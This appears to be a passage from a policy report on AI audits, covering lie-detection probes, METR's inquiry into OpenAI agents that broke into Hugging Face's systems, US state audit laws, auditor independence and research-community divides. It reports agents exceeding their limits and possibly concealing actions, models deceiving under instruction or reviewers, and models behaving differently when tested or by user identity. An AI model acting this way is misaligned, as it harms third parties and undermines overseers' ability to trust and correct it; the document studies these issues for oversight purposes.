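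For the lie detection task, Goyal and colleagues used an existing collection of transcripts in which a user asks a language model whether a statement is true. In some, the model had hidden instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Giving the probes access to one hidden layer raised their average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 they reached with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98.

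The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by changing its answer under pressure, the probes did no better than guessing on two of the language models. More training data often made these results slightly worse, and so did more access in some cases. The probes may have learned to recognise a model that is following instructions to deceive, which would not help them detect a model that lies for another reason.

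### From toy classifiers to real audits

Goyal and colleagues built small classifiers with known gaps, so they could score the auditor's accuracy and vary one resource at a time to see what it contributed. When two audits of a commercial product disagree, nobody can tell which was closer, because the true gap is unknown. The results support the general rule that an auditor can measure a property of a model's outputs from the outputs alone, but needs more access to check whether those outputs are genuine. This rule should hold for larger models too.

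These figures won't apply directly to frontier models. A frontier model that screens job applications reads free text, and its bias may change with the job or the wording of the prompt, so an audit could need far more than 100 queries. The study also trained its probes on more than a thousand similar models whose gaps were known, which no real auditor has. It had group labels for everyone, whereas most of the published audits in New York lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The study's maps of the grid are also optimistic, because they show the best of 64 runs on the test data for each combination.

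The manipulation test covers only one trick and assumes that the developer hands over real hidden layers from the substituted case. A developer prepared to lie about an answer might tamper with those too. An auditor with the weights could more simply run the query and compare the answers.

None of this contradicts Casper and colleagues' case, because no level of access in the grid lets the auditor retrain the model or search its training data, and none of the three tasks tests for a dangerous capability. Retraining may be the most important form of access for dangerous capability tests. Goyal and colleagues say that their curves do not represent all audits, and recommend that rules specify the access, data and computing power needed for each type. For bias audits of hiring software, this would mean giving auditors complete data on applicants before debating access to the model's internals,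 although finding the cause of a gap between groups could still require both the data and that access.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

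On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them not meant for release?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

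The first six questions resemble ones METR had already proposed for this kind of inquiry, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The inquiry did not cover anything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. These dates excluded related behaviour during training since May, and a breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

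The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They noted gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected. By the end they had about 1,300, with the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. To check whether the data was complete, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

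The researchers could not query the model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and made inaccessible to its own researchers too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It needed the models because there were too many long transcripts for people to read in six days. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. The researchers caught these agents making mistakes and wrote that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

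OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general account of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained. As a partial safeguard, METR could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and METR wrote that it had not.

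Goyal and colleagues cite the inquiry's short duration, narrow scope and redactions as evidence that nobody has settled what powers an auditor should have. The duration seems the least serious, since OpenAI twice extended it. The scope matters most. The researchers could explain how the agents behaved, but they had agreed not to judge whether OpenAI's precautions had been good enough, which would be the first question in an accountability audit. OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, says that the security company CrowdStrike was among the outside advisers OpenAI engaged to check key findings. METR did not see that account before publication and did not verify it.

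METR also disclosed that it relies on good relations with developers and knew its report could discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It wrote that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. Any evaluator who depends on developers' invitations faces the same pressure, and a legal right of access would remove much of it.

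## American audit requirements for frontier developers

METR could investigate the agents that attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI invited it to. Since 2024, American legislators have been trying to require outside audits of frontier developers, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require them. California has passed rules for the auditors, and six companies have each promised the White House to hire an auditor by the end of December.

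### From a veto to a mandate

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it was following the bill's safety rules, and to publish a redacted report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected in part that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them for critical decisions, an objection that could also have come from the accountability tradition.

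Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. A July 2025 draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Large developers must instead publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended, imposes similar duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither state requires an audit.

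Representative Daniel Didech proposed yearly audits in February 2025 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), but Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the new law's audit requirement applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must follow a published framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Each year, an independent auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law. The auditor must explain each failure and recommend improvements, and the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

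The audit checks the company's compliance and does not necessarily include testing a model. Developers also set their own capability thresholds, so a developer that chose lax thresholds and kept to them could get a clean report. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3 percent.

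| Measure | What the auditor checks | Who audits | How often | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Compliance with the bill's safety rules | An independent auditor the developer hires | Yearly | Redacted audit report |
| SB 53, California (2025) | No audit required | – | – | Developer's framework and model reports |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | No audit required | – | – | Developer's own safety disclosures |
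| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Compliance with the law; internal controls | An independent auditor the developer hires | Yearly from 2028 | Redacted audit report and summary |
| SB 813, California (2026) | Risks of an AI system, if a company asks | A verifier the state has designated | Voluntary | State's criteria for verifiers |
| AB 1405, California (2026) | Controls needed to comply with state law | An auditor on the state's register | No interval set; requires no audits | Auditor's registration details |

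### California's optional audits

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Together they regulate auditors without requiring any company to hire one.

SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide what applicants must show, including technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also set up a way to suspend or remove IVOs for conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

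A company might still want an IVO's approval if it helped in court, and the earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have helped considerably. In one draft, certification was a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later one presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, so the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. In the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is only relevant evidence. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, still promotes the original bargain in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, in which companies volunteer for verification in return for "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it". The legislature was right to weaken the legal protection, since nobody yet knows how well these organisations can detect a dangerous model.

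AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors, and from 2029 only those on it may sell or conduct covered audits. Under the rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. Anyone who worked for the client on the matter under audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during an audit. An earlier draft also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them start negotiating the day after they finish. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

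The register applies to audits of any kind of AI, not only frontier models. A covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. The law doesn't mention bias, but California prohibits discrimination in hiring, so a firm that checks an employer's controls against biased software would probably have to register. A firm that only calculates impact ratios for New York's Local Law 144 probably would not. Outsiders like Buolamwini and Gebru, who test a product without seeing the company's controls, would not need to register either, but the law gives them no protection from the company.

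### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. The commitment has no legal force. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

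The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them:

- By 31 December, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

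The auditors therefore arrive a month before the standards they might audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asked who would audit the auditors, and in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) she called the gap a giant loophole. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if the government required accreditation, but her question is still a good one.

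Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has offered to embed outside evaluators in the company. An embedded evaluator could watch how staff use a model internally, months before an outside tester gets an account. But such evaluators would work beside the people they were judging, and the company could end the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues set conditions for all auditors that would matter even more for embedded ones. They say auditors should see training processes, governance records and staff as well as the model, and be free to change the scope when they find something unexpected. The company may correct factual errors but should have no influence over the conclusions. People moving between the company and the auditor should wait out a cooling-off period.

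Congress is considering three stronger proposals. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan plan to license IVOs. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), the revised version sets no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could not dismiss them. None had become law by early December.

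### Who chooses and pays

Researchers in the accountability tradition had worked out what such schemes need several years earlier. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audits in fields such as finance, nursing homes and organic farming, and found five features that shape how they work:

- how somebody decides what to audit, and against which criteria
- how independent the auditor is, including who chooses and pays
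- what access and legal protection the auditor has
- what qualifications and methods the auditor needs
- what has to happen after the audit

Raji and colleagues worried that AI audits would repeat a problem with corporate environmental and social audits, where vague standards let companies buy a certificate without changing much. A company can also misuse a sound method. Clearview AI advertised its face recognition as 100 percent accurate across demographic groups under the ACLU's methodology, but that result didn't address the lawsuits over how the company had collected the faces.

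The same year, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a study of the algorithm auditing field based on a survey of 152 people and ten interviews. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and formal evaluation and possibly accreditation of auditors. They also wanted companies to tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and wanted auditors to consider reported harm and involve the people most likely to suffer it.

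By these standards, the new American rules are weakest on independence. In Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor, though Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. California has the same rule for IVOs. Auditors still have an incentive to please the developer so that they are hired again the next year.

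There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid matters. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly moved some factories to a different system. A central fund paid the auditors, who were randomly assigned to factories, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less.

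The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Rechecking smoke measurements is also easier than rechecking a frontier developer's internal controls, on which two competent auditors might honestly disagree. Still, none of the state laws includes random assignment or a central fund, and legislators could add either without waiting for better AI tests.

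California goes further than Illinois on accreditation. Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence in frontier safety, but Levi and colleagues describe no register or licence that would establish it beforehand. California's register is a weak quality check by itself, since auditors describe their own methods and the state must add a notice that registration is not an endorsement. IVO designation is more demanding because applicants must show that they are competent.

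Illinois has stronger publication rules than California, where a registered auditor gives the report to the client, who doesn't have to publish it. California's AB 1405 does require the report to describe any material gaps in the auditor's access. This disclosure would be valuable in any public report, because readers could then tell whether an auditor who reported no problems had enough access to find them.

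Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Outside auditors of AI generally lack such access. California protects an auditor's employees if they report their own firm's misconduct, but neither of its laws protects an auditor from a client that withholds records or switches auditors after an unfavorable report.

Someone also has to act on the auditor's findings. California leaves this to the developer being audited. In Illinois, a developer that fails to comply with the law can be fined, so the attorney general could use a critical report as evidence. This gives the audit some force, but it also gives the developer a reason to look for an auditor who won't write a critical report. Letting developers choose their own auditors therefore makes less sense as the consequences of an audit grow.

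### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a more ambitious audit than any of these laws require. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its data, and how it makes decisions about safety. They would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with regulations and industry best practice, so it could not pass by keeping weak promises.

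Audits differ a good deal in how much confidence they justify, and the word "audited" hides this. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
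| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

Suppose a developer states that it never runs an unreleased model without monitoring. At the lowest level, an auditor might test the monitoring system and accept the company's list of monitored models. At a higher level, the auditor would look for models missing from the list, perhaps by comparing it with the company's records of computer use. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that nobody had altered those records. METR's inquiry at OpenAI fell between the lowest and highest levels, since the researchers checked the supplied transcripts for gaps but could not search the company's systems.

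Much of the scheme comes from financial auditing. Accountants see confidential records and publish an opinion that investors can use without seeing the records themselves. Brundage and colleagues want a similar arrangement for AI, with standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its misleading accounts.

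The financial audit model fits frontier developers imperfectly because their systems change so quickly. An accountant can check a company's cash against its bank's records, and the rules for what counts as revenue change slowly. Frontier developers release new models every few weeks, so a yearly Illinois report might describe a model that customers have stopped using. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose giving each finding conditions under which it expires. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, reassess after a major release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

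Other parts of the proposal resemble work from the accountability tradition. Like Longpre and colleagues, Brundage and colleagues want safe harbors for good-faith research. They warn against audits becoming a box-ticking exercise, which AI Now predicted in 2023, and they study organisations as well as models. But none of their eight design principles gives people affected by an AI system a say in what auditors examine, which Costanza-Chock and colleagues wanted.

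### Doubts about the auditors

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI industry has already captured the leading evaluators. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluation from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. The paper imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

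According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting, and it doesn't require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. California's AB 1405 would address some of these gaps. An auditor could not accept a job with the audited company during the audit, and a family tie to the company would probably count as a relationship that impairs the auditor's judgement. But neither AEF-1 nor AB 1405 removes an auditor's worry that a harsh report will mean losing future access. METR acknowledged a similar pressure in its report on OpenAI.

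Some of the money comes from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through donations and careers, and many of whose members prioritize preventing AI catastrophe. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a large donor to AI safety work, both invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. This doesn't show that evaluators go easy on Anthropic, since a donor who fears a catastrophe has reason to want severe tests, even if owning shares also gives them a reason to want mild ones. Evaluators should tell readers about both interests, which would take little effort.

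Finding funding that leaves auditors more independent is harder. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they test. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body for accreditation and funding, which would be closer to the Gujarat design. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of them work for organisations that test frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in a growing market for audits.

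Redaction causes a different kind of mistrust. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report that withholds the facts and says only that, on private evidence, things look all right. Readers then have to trust the assessor instead of the company. The essay also describes a dilemma in how to score a company that withholds evidence. Marking the company down gives it a reason to disclose more but may produce a wrong score, while making a best guess gives a company with bad results a reason to hide them.

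Brundage and colleagues reply that publishing everything is unrealistic because some details have to stay confidential and need experts to interpret them. They would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a shorter one to the public. Redactions should not all be treated alike, though, and SB 813 has a useful rule for the reports that IVOs file about themselves. IVOs must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Legislators could apply the same rule to audits of developers.

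There may also be too few auditors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members are the developers, calls the field "relatively nascent" and says that few organisations can do the work. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) considers how AI assurance might become a profession, since practice so far is fragmented. A shortage is a reason to phase audits in, and Illinois has allowed until 2028. It is a weaker reason for having no mandate, because firms have little incentive to train auditors for work that nobody is obliged to buy. The White House's deadlines are harder to defend, since they gave companies four weeks to hire an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller specialists could work together or as subcontractors, which would help with expertise but would not add many experts by January.

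### Harms outside the audit

Even a competent and independent auditor will miss whatever the law doesn't require it to examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people" or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

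The warning fits Illinois's SB 315 well. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to commit suicide, or a model that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants, would not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Didech had proposed another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, that combined audits of frontier developers with published child protection plans, but SB 315 focuses on catastrophe. A narrow audit is easier to do properly, and other laws cover discrimination and dangerous products, but those laws don't require an auditor to examine the company.

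California has more room to avoid this, because SB 813 doesn't limit IVOs to catastrophic risks. Much will depend on the working groups that help the state agency write the standards. The law requires them to include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency may also consult consumer, labour and civil society organisations as appropriate, but it doesn't have to include them. If it leaves them out of the working groups, the people who study everyday harms will have to comment on standards others have drafted.

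Illinois may also have made separate bias audits harder to introduce. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that SB 315 bars local governments from regulating AI. If courts read that ban broadly, Chicago could not pass its own version of New York City's hiring law.

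## How far the two research communities share people, methods and criticisms

Two studies have measured how separate "AI safety" and "AI ethics" research are. Both fields cover more than the audits and capability tests compared in this report. AI safety also includes work on making models reliable with unusual inputs, and AI ethics also includes work on privacy and labour. Both studies found little contact between the fields, but their results depend on how each study sorted its papers.

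### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "red teaming", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They labelled papers with only safety terms as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and those with both as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, based on all their papers.

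Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of co-author links were within one community. The separate figures for each community imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If community made no difference to whom people worked with, roughly half of the links would have joined one of each.

Those three numbers add up to 100, which leaves no links for mixed authors, although 51 percent of authors were mixed. The calculation seems to have either left them out or assigned each one to a side. If it left them out, the 83.1 percent figure covers only the half of the network least likely to connect the two communities.

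The choice of terms and venues could push the result either way. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that mentions testing can be counted as mixed. But the study excludes preprints, and a lot of safety research appears only as preprints or on an organisation's website. People who publish only there may have even less contact with ethics researchers. Co-authorship also doesn't measure influence through reading, such as Shevlane and colleagues' use of the 2020 internal audit framework.

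Roytburg and Miller also found that 58.0 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the two communities pass through the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people. They conclude that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide and reflects a few prolific people connecting the whole network. Ethics researchers are also loosely connected to each other. Only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs. The small number of co-authorships between the communities is better evidence of a divide than the small number of people who connect them.

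### Who discusses whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what 3,555 papers say about the other field. They sorted papers by source. The 1,775 from two conferences, FAccT and AIES, counted as ethics. The 1,780 from an existing safety collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers counted as safety. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field's positions and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. Nineteen papers had no full text online, so they are not in these results:

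| Category | Engages with the other field | Combines their ideas | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | A lot | 72 |
| Critical bridging | A lot | A lot | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | A lot | Little | 32 |

Ethics papers account for 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. The total is small given how bitter the public argument was in 2023, but much of that argument took place in open letters, essays and the press, which the study doesn't cover.

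The 95.4 percent figure overstates how much the two fields deliberately ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they also count papers that had no reason to mention the other field, such as a study of wrongful arrests that doesn't discuss rogue AI. Without a comparison, such as how often robotics papers discuss computer vision, it is hard to know whether 95.4 percent is unusual. Sorting papers by venue also hides some contact between the fields. Casper and colleagues' paper on access counts as ethics because it appeared at FAccT, although several of its authors worked at Apollo Research.

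The smaller categories are uncertain too. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves to check the language model's scores. Agreement, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

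The 59 papers that engaged with the other field mostly discussed values and governance. None of them worked on making models robust to attack, whereas a fifth of the papers that didn't engage did. Public oversight, including auditing, came up in 13 of the 38 engaged papers from safety but only 1 of the 21 from ethics. These numbers are small, but they suggest that safety researchers are doing more to connect the fields on audits, a subject that ethics researchers developed earlier.

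### Attempts to join the methods

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, drew on both Shevlane and colleagues' paper on extreme risks and the 2020 internal audit framework. All the authors worked at Google DeepMind. They propose testing at three layers, each of which adds more context, and use misinformation as an example:

1. At the capability layer, testers measure how often the model produces false statements.
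2. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who the users are and whether the product labels its output clearly.
3. At the systemic impact layer, they look for damage to public knowledge or trust in the media, which may depend on whether a country has good fact-checkers.

Dangerous capability tests belong to the first layer, as do many fairness benchmarks, such as counts of stereotypes in a model's answers. The Cambridge biology trial belongs to the second because it measured what people achieved with the models. The third layer is the hardest to test because some effects appear only after millions of people use a system, when much else is changing too.

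Weidinger and colleagues collected every relevant evaluation they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most tested only the capability layer. They included 83 tests of how models represent social groups, but 60 of these covered only text, and many checked only a few traits, such as gender or skin colour. So the criticism that capability testers ignore context also applied to much of the work on bias in generative AI.

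Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, also propose three layers, but theirs depend on whom or what the auditor examines. Jonas Schuett also led the 2023 survey about AGI laboratories. Each kind of audit now has a rough counterpart in law:

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Closest current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, records and division of responsibility | Illinois's SB 315 |
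| Model | The trained model's abilities and limits, before release | The EU code of practice |
| Application | A product built on the model, continuously after release | New York's Local Law 144 |

The proposal's most useful idea is that each audit should inform the others. For example, an auditor who finds that a model handles some dialects badly would warn the companies that build on it. Auditors of those companies' products would then check for the problem and report back to the developer. Today's rules mostly don't require this sharing. An auditor working under Illinois's law has no duty to pass anything to an auditor of hiring software in New York, even if both are examining the same model. Mökander and colleagues also leave open who should carry out the audits.

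### A hiring process in Barcelona

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a whole hiring process instead of one piece of software. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, finds candidates for employers through TalentClue, a commercial platform. Agency staff turn the employer's request into search terms, the platform returns matching profiles, staff draw up a shortlist, and the employer chooses from it. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between September 2017 and September 2022.

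Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, which is not a statistically significant difference. The shortlists were less even:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
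| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The ratios for mid-salary jobs, full-time jobs and women aged 46 to 55 (0.77) fall below four-fifths. In 15 of 20 sectors, the vacancies matched to women had lower minimum pay on average than those matched to men. The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although people that age make up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, or somebody may have removed them from the data.

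A test of TalentClue's software alone would miss the employers' requirements, the search terms and the choice of shortlist, any of which could produce these gaps. Staff could also filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency kept no record of whether they did. But the audit can't show how much each step contributed, because Galdón-Clavell couldn't see how TalentClue matches candidates to jobs and had no data on the candidates' skills or experience.

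The contrast between fair totals and unfair details is also weaker than it looks, because the totals describe hiring and most of the gaps are in shortlisting. A simple comparison of shortlisting rates would have shown women about 6.5 percentage points behind men in 2017 and 1.3 points behind in 2022. That change supports Galdón-Clavell's case for continuous monitoring, since the result of a single audit would have depended on the year. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an audit firm that could benefit if more organisations followed this advice.

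### Whether a test measures what its name says

Researchers in both fields often complain that tests lack construct validity, which means the tests don't measure the quality they are named after. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked closely at the 163 papers outside the disengaged group and found that the most common theme was what counts as good evidence for a claim about safety. It came up in about three quarters of the papers from each field.

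*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis based partly on an internship in AI ethics at Google, gives an example from the sociotechnical side. Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google language model, how important family is, using several questions with nearly the same meaning. The answers changed depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant". A benchmark that used only one of these questions and reported the answer as one of LaMDA's values would partly measure the effect of the wording.

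In one example from AI safety, researchers trained probes to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal activations. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite, found that these probes might be detecting something else, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. If most of the false sentences in a probe's training data contained the word "not", the probe could score well just by detecting that word.

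The two fields probably didn't get this criticism from each other. Psychologists questioned the construct validity of intelligence and personality tests decades before either field existed, and both could draw on that work. Papers that put the two fields' ideas side by side without discussing each other's positions raised the theme of evidence most often, which also suggests that the fields worked in parallel. Neither bibliometric study traced the criticism through citations, though, so some borrowing is possible.

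Even an accurate measurement can be a poor guide to how much a problem matters. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations for *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. The researchers searched for biased choices and found 506 scenarios with a significant gap between groups. They then showed 500 people pairs of scenarios and asked which one more urgently needed review. The stakes and the number of people the situation could affect influenced these answers more than the size of the gap did. But some participants dismissed a bias because it matched a stereotype they believed, so a public vote isn't a reliable measure of importance either.

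### Behaviour under test

An audit can also go wrong if the tested party behaves differently for the auditor. Accountability auditors usually suspect the company of this. It may engage in fairwashing, which means making an unfair system look fair, for instance by substituting one response for another. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect such substitutions. Capability testers worry about companies cheating too, but also that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour without anyone at the company intending it.

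In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, an organisation that studies AI systems, reported a related problem in *user awareness in frontier models*. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, invented employees of the same organisations, celebrities and invented members of the public. The setup was realistic because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already tells the model a logged-in user's email address.

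Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower with famous AI figures than with ordinary users. Claude also graded answers slightly lower. These average differences are small, but some individuals had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 5 treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more often when they seemed to come from Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*.

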